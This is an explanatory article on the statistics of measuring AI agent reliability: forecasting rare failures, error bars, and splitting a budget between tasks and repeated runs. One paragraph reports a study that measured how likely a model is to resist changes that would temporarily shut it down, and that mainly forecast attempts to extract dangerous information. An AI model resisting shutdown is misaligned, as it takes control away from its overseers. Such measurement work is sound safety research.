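Averaged over the inputs that might arrive, the probability of at least one failure across n independently drawn inputs is 1 − (1 − F)^n, where F is the overall failure rate, so for a given n it depends only on F. However, the split between input and output randomness determines whether a small test can reveal F.

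System A always fails on one in 10,000 inputs and never on the rest, while system B fails at random in one in 10,000 runs of any input. If a test runs 1,000 inputs very many times each, B's failure rate can be measured on any one of them. About 90% of such tests would find no failures in A, because they would include none of the inputs on which it fails. Running the same inputs more times would not help.

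*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method developed at Anthropic for cases in between, where failure probabilities vary widely but smoothly from one input to another. Its basic quantity is the probability that an output sampled for a given query shows some unwanted behaviour, which is 1 − p(x) if the behaviour is failure at the task. A query with a probability of one in 1,000 can look safe in a handful of runs, but a precise measurement of that probability is evidence that a larger set of queries will contain some with higher probabilities.

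The method has four steps:

1. Draw a set of test queries from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. Measure each query's failure probability, e, and keep the ten largest.
3. Convert each one to a score, −log(−log e).
4. Fit a straight line that relates the scores to the logarithm of how rare such queries are, and extend the line to rarer ones.

A straight line in these scores is equivalent to a power law. Write Q(n) for the failure probability that only one query in n exceeds:

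$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-c}$$

Here C and c are positive fitted constants. Suppose the worst query in 100 fails with probability 0.0001 and the worst in 1,000 with probability 0.01. In base 10, −log Q has halved from 4 to 2. If it halves again with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, it will be 1 at 10,000 queries and 0.5 at 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries in which none failed more than 1% of the time would therefore predict that the worst query in 10,000 fails about 10% of the time and the worst in 100,000 about 32%.

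Jones and colleagues use the fitted line to forecast several quantities. The worst-query risk is the largest failure probability among n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%, so it counts inputs that fail routinely, like system A's. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure, given by the formula above. It can be high even if no single query fails often, as with system B.

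Most of their experiments concern people who try to extract dangerous information, rather than accidental failure. In one set of experiments closer to ordinary use, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants with various personalities in fields such as sales and medicine. They then gave the model questions with two possible actions, one of them undesirable, such as resisting changes that would temporarily shut it down. They used 100 to 1,000 sets of instructions to forecast the highest probability of the undesirable action among 10,000 to 90,000 sets.

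The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In the cases that matter most, where no test query had reached a probability of 0.5, the average error was 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the simpler method. An error of 0.14 is large for a probability, and the improvement is modest. The questions were also artificial, and a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does as an agent.

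This kind of forecast assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their habits. The forecast also assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data, which they checked only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. Because the line is fitted to ten points, a few unusual queries can tilt it.

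Measuring small failure probabilities also takes a lot of computation. The model's token probabilities give the chance of one exact output in a single pass, but most failures can take countless forms, so their probability has to be estimated by sampling. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in total. A test of that size would rarely be practical for an agent that takes several minutes per run.

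### Rare failures when the output is fixed

The method needs output randomness because it estimates the risk of failure on unseen queries by extrapolating from small failure probabilities on the tested ones. If the software always chose the most probable token and the arithmetic never varied, each input would either always succeed or always fail. All the test queries might then have a failure probability of exactly zero, leaving nothing to extrapolate from.

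In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) set the temperature to 0 and drew only the inputs at random. They estimated the share of inputs for which a chosen token has the highest score. At temperature 0, the within-task variance is zero, so all the variance is between inputs.

The two approaches count failures differently. In the earlier example of whether 91 is prime, the model gives the wrong answer, "Yes", a probability of 5%. Jones and colleagues would record a failure probability of 5% for that question. Wu and Hilton would record zero, because in their setup the model always chooses the answer with the higher score, which is "No". Their estimate would miss every failure that occurs only because of sampling.

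The researchers studied probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. A test of ordinary size that recorded only successes and failures would almost always estimate these as zero, so they used information from inside the model. One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the rare output more likely, then corrects for the alteration. If an input is 10,000 times more common in the altered distribution than in the real one, each failure on it counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. The average is correct if the altered distribution can produce every input on which the model can fail.

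Another approach records the model's internal activations, the numbers from which it computes its token scores, for n ordinary inputs, so it doesn't need to search for failing ones. It splits each set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part to make n² artificial cases. Some of these may produce the rare output even if none of the n real inputs did. The calculation assumes the two parts are independent, which they may not be.

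Wu and Hilton tested these approaches on three small models with one, two and four layers. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, while each method could use only about 65,000 runs. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. They still see a reason to pursue the other approach. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input, no search could find an input that leads to a particular output, but treating the output as random would immediately give the right probability.

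Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, kept the same setting but replaced the independence assumption. Their method starts with many sets of activations. At each stage, it discards those furthest from producing the rare output, copies the rest and shifts the copies slightly. If it keeps one tenth at each stage and takes six stages to reach the output, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

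The new method was more accurate than the older method of recombining activations on the one-layer and four-layer models, and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model, when overestimates and underestimates were weighted about equally. If underestimates matter much more, the older method could be better because it tends to overestimate. Someone deciding whether a system is safe enough might reasonably prefer that bias.

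None of this yet gives a failure rate for an agent in use. The inputs in Wu and Hilton's experiments were strings of independently drawn tokens, such as random fragments of Python code, and the "failure" was a single token that software could easily filter out. They call these the main limitations of their work.

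## How many tasks and how many repeats an estimate needs

Every run takes time and money, so a developer has to choose between testing more tasks and repeating the same ones. Running new tasks gives a more precise estimate of the average success rate than the same number of repeats. Repeats are needed to estimate pass^k and to measure precisely how a system does on a fixed set of tasks.

### The standard error of an average

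Repeating a test with new tasks and new runs would give a slightly different average. The standard error is the standard deviation of the average over such repetitions. An interval of about two standard errors on either side of the estimate contains the true value roughly 95% of the time.

Suppose a developer draws N tasks at random and runs each one m times. Write B for the between-task variance and W for the within-task variance. On one task, the share of successful runs varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/m, because averaging m independent runs divides the variance by m. Averaged over tasks, that is W/m. The value of p also depends on which task the developer happened to draw, and this adds B however large m is. Averaging over N independent tasks then divides the sum by N:

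$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{B + W/m}{N}$$

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gave this result for tests of language models, and Milletarì and Kundu later derived it for agents. Miller's example is a benchmark on which p is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, so B = 1/12 and W = 1/6. Doubling the number of tasks always halves the variance. In this example, running each task twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, running it four times cuts it by half, and further repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds.

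This holds only if the tasks are independent. Miller calculated the standard error for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The result was 0.44 points assuming all questions were independent, but three times as large, 1.34 points, after accounting for a model's tendency to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together.

### Five repeats of 87 tasks

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reports a between-task variance of 0.143 and a within-task variance of 0.040 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which attempted 87 long professional tasks five times each. With one run per task, the standard error is √(0.183/87), or 4.6 percentage points. Five runs per task reduce it to √(0.151/87), or 4.2 points, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 4.1. Using the same 435 runs on 435 different tasks would have reduced it to 2.1 points.

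These tasks award partial credit, so a run can score anywhere between 0 and 1. The formula still applies, because its derivation needs only independent runs and a finite variance, but W is now the average variance of the score within a task and no longer equals the average of p(1 − p). The published figures cannot describe pass-or-fail results, because the 19.3% pass rate would give a total variance of 0.193 × 0.807 = 0.156, while the two parts add up to 0.183. The 4.6 and 4.2 points are therefore errors in the average score, not the pass rate.

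The pass rate shows much the same pattern. Twelve tasks passed in all five runs, and another 12 passed in only some. Together with the overall pass rate, these counts put W between 0.028 and 0.041, so the standard error falls from 4.2 points with one run per task to 3.8 or 3.9 with five.

The between-task variance of 0.143 may be slightly too high, because run noise also makes the five-run averages differ between tasks. This noise contributes W/5, or 0.008. If the 0.143 includes it, the true between-task variance is about 0.135, and both standard errors are about 0.1 points lower. The conclusion stays the same.

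Sediqin and colleagues also found a problem that a standard error from a single round of testing would not reveal. In the 87-task round, 22 tasks (25%) moved between pass, partial credit and fail. When they tested 50 of those tasks in a separate round of five runs each, 23 (46%) moved, when about 13 would be expected. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, so the system may have behaved differently in the two rounds despite identical settings.

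Repeats add little precision for other models too. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the prompt. On average, 80% of problems either passed all five runs or failed all five, which leaves little run noise to average away. Even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one, compared with 12% for Sonnet 4.6 above. The study used a temperature of 0.3, and repeats would probably help more at higher temperatures or on a benchmark with more tasks of medium difficulty.

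### Dividing a fixed number of runs

With R runs in total and m runs per task, a developer can test R/m tasks, and the variance of the average is (mB + W)/R. This variance grows with m whenever tasks differ, so one run per task gives the lowest variance. The table shows the standard errors for 600 runs if p is uniformly distributed, as in Miller's example.

| Runs per task | Tasks | Error in the average success rate | Error in pass^2 |
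|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 2.0 points | no estimate |
| 2 | 300 | 2.4 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 120 | 3.1 points | 3.3 points |
| 20 | 30 | 5.5 points | 5.7 points |

Estimating pass^2 takes at least two runs per task, and two is also the best number in this example because the tasks differ so much. If every task had p = 0.5, testing 200 tasks three times would give a smaller error than testing 300 tasks twice.

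Milletarì and Kundu's framework adds an exact formula for the error in pass^k. The unbiased estimate for one task averages over all subsets of k trials, and these subsets overlap. Two subsets that share r trials contain 2k − r different trials, so they both succeed with probability p^(2k−r). This gives the variance

$$\sum_{r=1}^{k} \frac{\binom{k}{r}\binom{m-k}{k-r}}{\binom{m}{k}}\left(p^{2k-r} - p^{2k}\right)$$

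where the fraction is the chance that two randomly chosen subsets share exactly r trials. For p = 0.5, k = 2 and three trials, the variance is 0.104. The true value is 25%, and the standard error is 32 points, so three trials say very little about a single task. For a whole benchmark, the average of this variance over tasks takes the place of W/m, and the variance of p^k takes the place of B. Milletarì and Kundu apply the same step again to go from tasks to groups of tasks, such as hotel booking and car insurance.

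The rule of one run per task assumes that a new task costs nothing to make. In practice, someone has to write the task and check its grader. Zhou and colleagues let a new task cost c_t and a run cost c_r, and minimise the variance for a fixed total cost. The best number of runs per task is then

$$m^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{W}{B}\cdot\frac{c_t}{c_r}}$$

Their pooled estimate of W/B is 0.28, and Sonnet 4.6's figures give the same ratio. At that ratio, repeats become worthwhile once a task costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs per task is optimal when it costs nearly 90 times as much. The exact number of runs matters little, since even if tasks cost a tenth as much as that, five runs would widen the interval by only 9% compared with the optimum. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat is to estimate B and W, and they recommend a pilot with two or three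 runs per task to do so.

*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a compromise for a benchmark that already exists, using the example of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If not every task has to be tested, the evaluator skips a random subset and uses the saved runs to repeat the others more often. The evaluator decides how many tasks to skip by weighing what the extra repeats would show against the uncertainty about the untested tasks.

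Part of the budget can also go to testing other wordings of the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, to differences between questions. Its procedure therefore adds questions first, then adds new wordings once all 200 questions are in use.

### Spending repeats where results vary

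Tasks that always succeed or always fail need few repeats. For Sonnet 4.6, the median standard deviation between runs of a task was 0.007 across all 87 tasks and 0.350 across the 22 tasks that changed category. Suppose a developer cares only about these 87 tasks and knows in advance which ones vary. Running the 65 stable tasks once and the other 22 about 17 times each would use the same 435 runs but cut the variance from run noise by roughly 70%.

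Neyman allocation gives each task a number of runs proportional to the standard deviation of its results. Developers don't know these standard deviations beforehand, so *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) uses a pilot round to estimate them and then divides the remaining runs accordingly.

Pooling the two rounds can bias the estimate if the pilot results determine which tasks get more runs. Suppose a task has p = 0.9 and gets two pilot runs, then 18 more only if the pilot results differ. Both pilot runs succeed 81% of the time, giving an estimate of 100%. The results differ 18% of the time, and the pooled estimate then averages 86%. Both runs fail 1% of the time, giving an estimate of 0%. The average estimate is therefore 96.5%, which is 6.5 points too high. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* avoids this bias by giving every task some new runs after the pilot and fixing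 the weight of each round before the test begins.

### Why repeated runs don't count as extra tasks

A common mistake is to treat all N × m runs as independent. Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with a simulated test of 20 tasks, each run 20 times. The average was 48.3%. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure for new tasks of the same kind is 7.3 points, because the test covered only 20 tasks.

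If the developer cares only about those 20 tasks, the variance no longer includes B and is W/(Nm). The standard error is then 2.0 points, and more repeats can make it as small as desired. This calculation suits a company that wants to know whether an update broke any of its existing test cases, but not one that wants to predict how often new requests will fail.

In Zhou and colleagues' data, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set. They ranked the 16 models and compared each with the next. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs were too close to tell apart.

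Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce run noise unless the system will also run at the lower temperature. Suppose each question has a one-word true-or-false answer and p is uniformly distributed at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the model always gives the more likely answer, so every p above 0.5 becomes 1 and every p below it becomes 0. W falls from 1/6 to zero, but B triples from 1/12 to 1/4. More repeats could have averaged out the run noise at temperature 1, but they can't reduce B.

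### Detecting a real improvement

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much a benchmark score varies when the same setup is run repeatedly. They tested three coding models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, with ten passes through the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified for each combination, or 60,000 task runs in total. Across combinations, the gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

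Temperature 0 did not reduce the standard deviation for any combination of model and harness. In one harness, for example, Qwen3-32B scored between 19.8% and 25.2% at temperature 0. The standard deviation was 1.8 points, compared with 1.4 at temperature 0.6. Ten scores give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this is weak evidence that temperature 0 makes scores less stable.

Someone who compares two agents on one pass each can easily mistake this noise for progress. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two passes by the same agent differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time. To calculate how many passes a comparison needs, write σ for the standard deviation and Δ for the true improvement. Each agent needs about

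$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

passes. The 2.8 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none.

| True improvement | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 passes | 36 passes | 51 passes |
| 2 points | 2 passes | 9 passes | 13 passes |
| 5 points | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes |

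Each pass covers all 500 tasks, so detecting a 2-point improvement at the median σ takes 9,000 runs across the two agents. The formula also treats σ as known. One or two passes are enough only if earlier tests have measured σ, since a single pass gives no estimate of it.

This calculation holds the 500 tasks fixed. A better score on them may not carry over to other coding issues, so Miller's formula for a comparison includes the differences between tasks. Both models attempt the same N tasks, m times each. Write D for the variance over tasks in the difference between their success probabilities, and W₁ and W₂ for their within-task variances:

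$$N = \frac{2.8^2\,(D + W_1/m + W_2/m)}{\Delta^2}$$

Using the same tasks for both models helps because many tasks are easy for both or hard for both, and that shared difficulty cancels out. If p is uniformly distributed for each model and the two have a correlation of 0.5, D is 1/12. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes about 3,600 tasks with one run per task for each model, or 1,300 with five. Five runs cut the number of tasks by almost two thirds but raise the total runs per model from 3,600 to 6,500. With unlimited repeats, the formula gives about 730 tasks. Miller's published figure is 969 because he uses 1/9 for D, which doesn't follow from his assumptions.

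Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen3.8-27B on 104 hotel-booking tasks before and after extra training. The success rate rose by 9.3 points, with a reported standard error of 1.1. Random variation between runs would by itself produce a standard error of almost exactly 1.1 points, so the reported figure appears to leave out differences between tasks. The result is strong evidence that the training helped on these 104 tasks, but the standard error would be larger for an estimate of the improvement on booking requests in general.

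Individual tasks are much harder to judge. Across the whole benchmark, the observed success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Only 164 of the changes were statistically significant, even though each version ran every task 20 times.

### When a test finds no failures

If a system fails with probability f on each independent run, n runs all succeed with probability (1 − f)^n. The largest f that would still produce a clean test at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − f)^n = 0.05. Solving for f gives the 95% upper bound:

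$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 1,000 inputs drawn at random from real use are each tried once without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the overall failure rate is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded.

Fifty inputs tried 20 times each also give 1,000 successful runs, but they support a much weaker conclusion. If a share s of inputs always fails, the test misses all of them with probability (1 − s)^50, which is still 5% when s is 5.8%. Up to about 5.8% of inputs could therefore fail every time, and the overall failure rate has the same bound, because repeats can't reveal failures on inputs that the test never included.

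As in the comparison of systems A and B, trying more inputs once each is never worse at exposing failures than repeating fewer inputs. If an input fails, the developer can then rerun it to find out whether it fails regularly. The original failure should not count toward the estimate of p, since it is the reason for choosing that input.

The number of repeats limits how precisely we can estimate the success rate of a particular task. If a task succeeds in 20 out of 20 runs, the usual estimate of the standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/20), is zero because the observed rate p̂ is 1. Milletarì and Kundu point out that this zero arises only because the formula uses the observed rate in place of the unknown true rate p. The exact bound is more useful, and it shows with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.05^(1/20), or 86%. Showing that a single task fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 runs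 without a failure.

A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which values of p are plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. With a beta prior, which has parameters a and b, the update adds the number of successes to a and the number of failures to b. A uniform prior has a = b = 1, so 20 successes and no failures give a = 21 and b = 1. The updated distribution has an average of 21/22, or 95.5%, and puts a 95% probability on p being above 87%. The chance that the next 20 runs also succeed is 21/41, or 51%.

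With so few runs, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. In the earlier fit for GPT-5.4 on business tasks (a ≈ 0.665, b ≈ 0.352), many tasks have p near 1. With that fit as the prior, the same 20 successes give an average p of 98% and a 79% chance that the next 20 runs all succeed. This prior is reasonable for another task from the same benchmark, but it could be far too optimistic for a new kind of request. Under either prior, no number of successes can establish that p is exactly 1.

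## Whether newer models are more consistent

Newer models succeed in every trial on more tasks than older models did. Much of this comes from higher accuracy, because a model that is more likely to succeed in one run is also more likely to succeed in all five of five runs. It is less clear whether results now vary less from run to run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found only small gains in reliability over 24 months of model releases, but Google reports significant progress within six months on Humanity's First Exam, its set of simple questions. These findings can both be right because the two evaluations measure different things.

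### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from early 2024 models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks came from τ-bench's airline tasks and from GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require an assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps.

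To measure how often repeated runs agree, write p̂ₜ for the share of successful runs on task t and T for the number of tasks. Outcome consistency is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat p_t - 1\right)^2$$

With five runs, a task contributes 1 if all the runs agree, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. These values come from the formula (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the fraction of runs that succeed. The formula is derived by dividing the variance, p̂(1 − p̂), by its maximum of 0.25, which occurs when half the runs succeed, and subtracting the result from 1. A task with a true success rate of 0.5 still scores 0.2 on average over five runs, because some runs agree by chance.

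Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but the study's overall reliability score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency was modest for all models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, on the project's results site, contains the same conclusions.

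The flat trend in the overall score is weak evidence about repeated trials, because outcome consistency makes up only one ninth of the score. The rest measures how similar the agent's actions and costs are between runs, how well it handles tool faults, altered data formats and reworded requests, and whether its stated confidence matches its results. Most models already score close to the maximum on tool faults and altered formats, so those parts can hardly rise.

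The temperature settings may also have put some newer models at a disadvantage. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 where they could. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, don't allow this, so they ran with the providers' defaults. If those defaults include random sampling, these models had a source of variation that the others lacked.

### Progress on simple questions

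Google says its exam tests whether a model solves simple tasks and slight variations of them every time, so the exam measures success rather than agreement between runs. Suppose a model's success probability p on some prompt rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The chance of four successes in four runs rises from 0.01% to 66%, but the consistency formula, with p in place of p̂, gives 0.64 in both cases. A model can therefore improve greatly on the exam without any change in outcome consistency.

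The tasks also differ. The exam involves no tools or long conversations in which a small early difference can grow, while on GAIA, agents use the open web. A model that answers short questions consistently may still be inconsistent on tasks that take many steps.

Google's benchmark may exaggerate the progress because it favours prompts that models had already failed. Some of those failures were due to chance, so even the same models would do somewhat better if retested. Newer models may also have different weaknesses, which prompts chosen from older models' failures could miss. Google built the benchmark and also makes some of the models it tests, so an independent replication would be useful.

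### A system that always fails is also consistent

One objection to outcome consistency is that a useless system can get a perfect score. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists results for 13 agents on 26 airline tasks. The least accurate agent, at 32.1%, has the second-highest outcome consistency, 0.69, while an agent with 78.5% accuracy has 0.50.

Models can also be consistent on hard tasks because they fail every time. Rabanser and colleagues found that some models became more consistent as GAIA's questions got harder, probably because they always failed the hardest ones. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents try to rebuild circuits by experimenting with the circuits' pins. GLM-5.3's and Qwen3.8-Max's scores hardly differ between two runs of a task, but only because both runs score near zero. GPT-6 Astra's scores differ by 15.4 points on average, yet it passes both runs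 on 27.8% of the tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that consistency complements accuracy and that predictable failure has practical value. If an agent always fails the same tasks, its developers can find and fix the failures or send those requests to a person, which they can't do if it fails on different tasks each time. This is a good reason to report both accuracy and consistency, but it doesn't make consistency a measure of progress.

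A change that improves a model's decisions can also make them less consistent. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents working with data from industrial quality projects stop when an intermediate result rules out the next analysis. In one task, inspectors disagree too much about which circuit boards are defective, so an agent should not go on to analyse the reject rates. On a set of 32 tasks, GPT-6 Astra made the right choice in only 21% of the cases where it should have stopped or changed course. When it was told that a justified stop counted as completing the project, the figure rose to 70%, but the share of tasks on which three attempts led to different verdicts also rose, from 4% to 12%. Astra also correctly continued less often, in 70% of cases instead of 81%.

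Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy more than Rabanser and colleagues suggest when they call their measures independent of it. The average of the squares in the formula cannot be smaller than the square of the average, so if μ is the average success rate, consistency is at least (2μ − 1)². This minimum is 0 when μ is 50% and 0.81 when μ is 5% or 95%. A model that improves from 5% to 50% will often become less consistent, and if it improves further to 95%, its consistency must be at least 0.81.

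### What pass^k adds to accuracy

Unlike outcome consistency, pass^k gives no credit for repeated failure. The objection to pass^k is that it rises with accuracy and may rank models in nearly the same order as accuracy does. Rabanser and colleagues answer a broader version of this objection, that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. They agree that this is true of a model that never fails, but point out that current agents are far from that and that researchers keep making harder benchmarks.

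The Princeton results can be used to test the objection. With five runs per task, the within-task variance is (1 − C)/3.2, and subtracting it from the accuracy gives pass^2. Ranking the 13 airline agents by pass^2 instead of accuracy swaps only two neighbouring pairs, though rounding leaves two other near-ties undecided. Pass^2 therefore doesn't help in choosing the best agent from this list.

It adds more when two agents have similar accuracy:

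| | Agent with C = 0.65 | Agent with C = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.2% | 56.2% |
| Both of two runs succeed | 48% | 36% |
| At least one of two runs succeeds | 70% | 77% |

The agent on the left is better for work that has to succeed every time. If a checker can catch failures and request one retry, the agent on the right is better, even though its accuracy is lower. With only 26 tasks, some of the difference may be chance, but someone comparing only accuracy would not see that the choice may depend on whether retries are possible.

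DMAIC-Bench allows a comparison of newer models on identical tasks. Peng and colleagues ran 13 models three times on each of 97 tasks, and an attempt succeeded only if every decision in it was correct. Adding up their results for the different types of task gives these totals:

| Model | Average success rate | At least one success in three | Three successes in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 31% | 33.0% | 28.9% |
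| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28–29% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28% | 37.1% | 19.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 26% | 28.9% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25% | 28.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 16% | 22.7% | 10.3% |

GPT-6 Astra solved 32 tasks at least once and 28 on every attempt, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 at least once and 22 on every attempt. Astra's result changed between attempts on 4 tasks, compared with 12 for Sol and 17 for GLM-5.3-Flash. This is some of the best evidence that a newer model can be more consistent without being able to solve more tasks, but it comes from one pair of models with three attempts per task, and the difference between 4 and 12 tasks could partly be luck.

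The grading is also strict. An attempt fails if the agent runs an analysis that an earlier result had ruled out, even if its report doesn't rely on that analysis. Experts reviewed 32 such failures and found that 15 of the reports had left out the invalid result or used an acceptable alternative.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) found a much larger gain from a stronger model. It compared Luna with the stronger Sol at diagnosing the root causes of faults, with three runs per case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, but the share solved in some runs and not others was 7% to 8%, compared with 32% to 36% for Luna. Nearly all of the improvement came from cases that Luna already solved in some runs.

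That gain in consistency doesn't carry over to every kind of work. On DMAIC-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna had mixed results across three attempts on 14 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 12. One likely reason is that the models were closer to the maximum score on the diagnostic cases. With the better diagnostic methods, even Luna solved about 85% of those cases at least once, so Sol could solve most of them every time. On DMAIC-Bench, both models failed about two thirds of the tasks in all three attempts.

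### Faulty tasks

A benchmark can make agents look less reliable than they are if its tasks or answers are wrong. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues identified faults in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. Some answer keys contain the wrong passenger details. Others require actions that the airline's policy forbids, such as cancelling a non-cancellable flight. Some instructions are ambiguous, and some tasks ask for flights on dates that have already passed.

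Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26 tasks in their main results. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 13 agents on all 50. Averaging over the agents in each list, and calculating pass^2 as before, gives:

| Average over 13 agents | 26 cleaned tasks | All 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 44% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| pass^2 | 47% | 29% |

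Accuracy and pass^2 are each about 18 points lower on the full set, but outcome consistency is the same. The two lists may not contain exactly the same agents, so the averages are only roughly comparable. But Rabanser and colleagues found a similar result in their own comparison, where accuracy rose for all the agents on the cleaned tasks while consistency did not rise reliably.

Task faults can affect pass^k and consistency differently. If an answer key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids, an agent that follows the policy fails every time, so the task lowers pass^k but counts as perfectly consistent. If the instructions are ambiguous, the agent may choose different reasonable readings in different runs, which lowers both measures. The averages suggest that faults of the first kind dominate, or that the two kinds roughly cancel out in the consistency score.

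Faulty tasks therefore do lower pass^k substantially. If the two lists are comparable, agents succeeded in only about 25% of runs on the 24 faulty tasks. The airline scores that Yao and colleagues published in 2024 included those tasks, so they are probably too low. But faulty tasks don't explain the inconsistency, because on the cleaned tasks an agent that succeeded once still failed the next run about 24% of the time.

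### How instability is spread over tasks

An agent's overall score can be steady across runs while its results on individual tasks vary. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) tested coding assistants on 16 scenarios, each with a relaxed and a mildly rude simulated user, for a total of 32 test points. They ran one model, GLM-5.1, through the whole set five times, and its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 100. Yet 16 of the 32 points passed the automated checks in some runs and failed them in others.

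The right-hand column shows the numbers to expect if every point had the same 72.5% chance of passing, which is the model's average.

| Passes in five runs | Test points | Expected with equal chances |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 12.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Many more points passed every time than would have if all points were equally likely to pass, so the instability is concentrated in some of the scenarios. Podivilov and colleagues call these a small set, but they make up half the test. The true number of unstable points may be higher, since a point with a 90% chance of passing each run has a 59% chance of passing all five. The researchers chose GLM-5.1 because it was good enough to complete many scenarios but unsteady enough to show variation, so a stronger model would probably have fewer unstable points.

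Models also differ in which tasks they perform inconsistently. DMAIC-Bench has 48 tasks in which the agent should carry on to the end and 31 in which it should stop early. Kimi K3 had mixed results on 4 of the 48 and 8 of the 31, while GLM-5.3 had mixed results on 12 of the 48 and 3 of the 31. GPT-6 Astra had no mixed results on the 31 tasks; it succeeded all three times on 10 and failed all three times on the other 21. The remaining 18 tasks in the benchmark require a change of course partway through. Eight of the 13 models each failed all 54 of their attempts at these tasks.

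A general claim that one model is more consistent than another can be wrong for a particular use. A company choosing between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 would need to run tasks like its own several times on each model.

### Whether anyone repeats the same task

Critics can also object that almost no one sends a model the same request 20 times from the same starting point. The chance that 20 randomly chosen tasks all succeed is μ²⁰, not pass^20. For GPT-5.4 on the business tasks described earlier, μ²⁰ is 0.02%, while pass^20 is about 25%, so pass^20 greatly overstates the chance of completing 20 different tasks without a failure.

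But some tasks are done repeatedly. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves a refund request in three of five attempts and denies it in the other two. Each customer asks only once, but two customers in the same situation can get different answers, which exposes the airline to complaints and possibly legal claims. They also mention coding agents in automated software pipelines, where developers expect the same input to give the same output. Varied output is useful in a brainstorming tool, however, and they advise leaving out measures that conflict with a product's purpose.

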